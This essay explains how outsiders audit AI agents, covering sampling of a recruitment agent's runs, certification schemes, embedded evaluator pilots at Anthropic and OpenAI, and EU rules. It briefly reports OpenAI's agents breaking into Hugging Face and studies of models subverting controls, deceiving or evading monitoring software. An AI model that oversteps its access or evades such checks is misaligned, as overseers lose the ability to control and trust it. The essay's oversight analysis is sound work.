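No auditor will read all 2,000 of the agent's monthly runs. Suppose an auditor reads 300 chosen at random and finds that the agent broke no rules in any of them. If the agent breaks a rule in a share p of its runs, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the agent would still break a rule in 20 of its 2,000 monthly runs.

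The same reasoning gives the number of clean runs, n, needed to rule out a rate of p or higher:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The auditor needs about 3,000 runs, a month and a half of the agent's work, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs. An auditor who stopped at 300 would miss the fault 74 per cent of the time.

One violation among the 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent. Replacing a run because the employer considers its violation a one-off would make the calculation meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor notices only half of them, finding none in 300 runs is consistent with a rate of 2 per cent, or 40 runs with violations a month. Adding a few known violations to the sample can test whether the auditor misses any.

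The auditor must check that nobody has altered the log, then draw the runs from a complete list. Thirty good runs picked by the provider show what the agent can do, but prove nothing about its other runs.

A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find faults with a known warning sign. If 40 of the month's runs contain a tool error followed by a rejection request, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of them. It makes more sense for the auditor to read all 40 and sample from the rest, as long as the two results are reported separately.

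At the reading speed assumed earlier, reading 300 runs takes about 33 hours, and reading 3,000 takes about 333. For serious, rare faults, testing the control is often a better use of the auditor's time than counting outcomes. If the applicant database is supposed to block every rejection that lacks an approval, the auditor can inspect that rule and spend an afternoon trying to get round it. This can reveal a gap that the agent hasn't yet used, which wouldn't show up in any sample of past runs.

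### What companies publish about their agents

Someone without access to the log has to work from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such documents to study 30 widely used agents, selected from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five operated a browser or computer, and 13 automated business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, from its price to its emergency stops, making 1,350 in all.

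The index has no public information for 135 of its 240 fields on safety. Safety accounts for 18 per cent of all fields but well over half of the 227 empty ones. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Most agents didn't disclose to users or third parties by default that they were AI.

The counting looks careful, since a second annotator reviewed every entry and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 fields. But the researchers read documents and tried demonstrations without testing how the agents behaved. An empty field may therefore mean that a company did no safety testing or that it didn't disclose its tests, and a completed field may contain a false claim. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

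The information also stops at 31 December 2025, seven months before the EU's disclosure duty began. Some companies have probably changed their defaults since then, so the finding on disclosure isn't a reliable description of current agents. This is the second index, after one for 2024, but Staufer and colleagues changed the selection rules and questions so much that comparing the two editions field by field would be misleading.

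The index excludes agents built for a single field of work, so an employer won't find its recruitment software there. The employer can still ask the provider about the index's eight safety fields, which include guardrails, isolation from other systems and outside testing. A provider that has done this work should be able to answer within days.

### What a certificate leaves unproven

Certification gives an outsider access to some of a company's unpublished records. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, a certifier first reads the company's policies and risk assessments. It then interviews staff and examines a selection of records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

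The company decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also lists which of the standard's controls it applies and gives reasons for leaving any out. A buyer should ask for the statement of scope and the list of controls, because a recruitment software company could hold a valid certificate that covers its customer support but not the agent.

Even a certificate that covers the agent mostly concerns the company's procedures, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio. A provider whose agent selects women at 0.77 times the rate of men could keep its certificate if it had measured the gap, recorded it and followed its own procedure for deciding what to do about it.

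Schemes for agents try to fill this gap by testing the product. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines an audit of the agent's provider with technical tests repeated at least every quarter. Its areas include security, reliability and accountability, but there is no separate area for fairness. Quarterly testing improves on inspecting policies once a year, but it is still slow for an agent whose provider changes the model or instructions every few weeks. The testers also examine the provider's set-up, without the employer's selection criteria or calendar connections. The employer should find out which version they tested and run its own regression set on the version it uses.

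### METR's access at Anthropic

Certificates and public documents reveal little about how a developer trained a model or what the model did before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for covert misbehaviour and sells that expertise, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because a test shortly before release can't prevent harm that a model did inside the company months earlier.

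"Embedded" evaluators work inside the developer and see some of what its staff see. In an early pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

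Two outside reviews show how much their terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's older agreement, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

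METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far better access. It covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. The earlier reviewers saw little that Anthropic needed to hide, so fewer redactions do not show that the older arrangement was more open. Better measures are whether the evaluators could publish a conclusion the company disliked and whether they could tell readers what was missing.

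In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's approach to transparency, published on 14 October, also allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

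This arrangement is good for exposing a company that overstates its safety, but less good for settling a disagreement. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task and gets only the access agreed for that task.

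Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. The nonprofit lab Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the lab's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's.

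| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Two public reports | A public report, with no results on internal-only models |
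| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected the findings | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

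METR's work at OpenAI is separate from its work at Anthropic. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. METR also proposed another test of the software that monitors OpenAI's models on 14 October, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to it. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, so it shouldn't count for much as an outside check.

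The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public won't learn what it finds, even though the main reason to embed evaluators is to check what happens before release. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will have the evidence. This is better than producing only a redacted report, but it depends on the committee acting on what it learns.

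Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a remark it misunderstood as a finding, but it also makes a worried engineer's account hard to use. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Judging by the published terms, they are right about access. The pilots are still voluntary and the assessors are credible, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Whether OpenAI widens access then will show more about its intentions than the size of the first pilots does.

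### Why access isn't enough

An evaluator can have full access to a company's documents and still reach no firm conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

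Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This would work well for the recruitment agent too. An auditor could test the claim that "in the last quarter, the impact ratio for women was at least 0.80 for every type of job", but not a claim as vague as "We take fairness seriously".

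The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants developers to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it lets the company choose when it is inspected. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. A short delay protects users when a finding would help attackers, but it needs a fixed end date so that the company can't use it to block publication.

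Both financial ties and shared beliefs can raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but few organisations could afford to do it for long. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a grave danger. Such ties don't show that a finding is wrong, but they are a good reason to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and to publish methods that others can repeat.

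Evaluators who hold a company's secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but calls the incidents near-misses. Confidentiality is therefore a legitimate reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, but a much weaker reason to stop them from stating their conclusions.

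An employer cannot learn from any of these arrangements whether its recruitment agent treats applicants fairly. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce examine advanced models for dangers such as deception and loss of control. Their reports can help an employer choose a model, but somebody else has to check what the agent does with that model.

### What governments require

According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting that pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the pilots do meet it, the pledge lets each company decide how much its evaluators can see. The pledge is also voluntary and doesn't cover companies that merely use AI in hiring.

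EU regulators don't need a company's consent. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as the one inside the recruitment agent. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers as heavily as companies that breach the disclosure duty. It has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, though a request isn't a finding that either company broke the law. A developer can be fined for giving the Office misleading answers, whereas it risks only bad publicity if it disappoints an embedded assessor.

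The recruitment agent itself will come under national authorities when the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. For recruitment systems, the provider will carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent inspection before the product goes on sale, and the authorities can examine the documents afterwards. An employer that wants an outsider's opinion before it starts using the agent will have to pay for one or insist that the provider does.

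### Commissioning an audit of the recruitment agent

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest what an employer's contract with an auditor should contain, even for a much smaller job:

- The board's audit committee appoints the auditor and agrees a fee that doesn't depend on the result.
- The auditor chooses which runs to examine and can read the original log, including refused tool calls.
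- The employer may correct factual errors and protect personal data, but can't change conclusions.
- The report lists any access the employer or provider refused, and how that affected the findings.
- The audit committee receives the full version, and applicants can read a summary.

The auditor also needs the provider's cooperation, so the employer should secure a right of audit when it buys the software. Without that right, the provider can refuse to show the agent's instructions or test results, and the auditor can judge only the agent's outputs.

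In a first audit, the auditor can sensibly start with the controls, trying to send a rejection without approval and to open one candidate's file from another's chat. The auditor can then recalculate the impact ratios from the original applications, which catches mistakes that a check of the employer's arithmetic would miss, such as leaving out people who gave up during the chat. After that, the auditor can move on to the 300 random runs and to test tasks that the provider has never seen, since a provider can tune an agent to pass a familiar regression set.

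If the auditor charges €150 an hour, reading the 300 runs costs about €5,000, or roughly 20 cents for each of the year's 24,000 applications. Reading 3,000 would cost about €50,000, and most employers could make better use of the difference by repairing faults. A small firm that hires ten people a year can reasonably rely on the provider's outside audit and check a few dozen of its own runs, provided the audit covered the version the firm uses.

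Candidates' privacy affects how the auditor works more than whether the audit can take place. The auditor can work on the employer's premises with the coded log and open a CV or transcript only when a run needs explaining. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to restrict the auditor. A provider may have good reason to keep its instructions out of a public report, but it has little reason to withhold them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

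The employer also has to decide whether its lawyers should commission the work. In the United States, legal privilege may then keep applicants from obtaining the results, as it did with Workday's bias tests. An employer can reasonably use a privileged review to look for problems early, but it shouldn't present that review to applicants as independent proof that the agent is fair.
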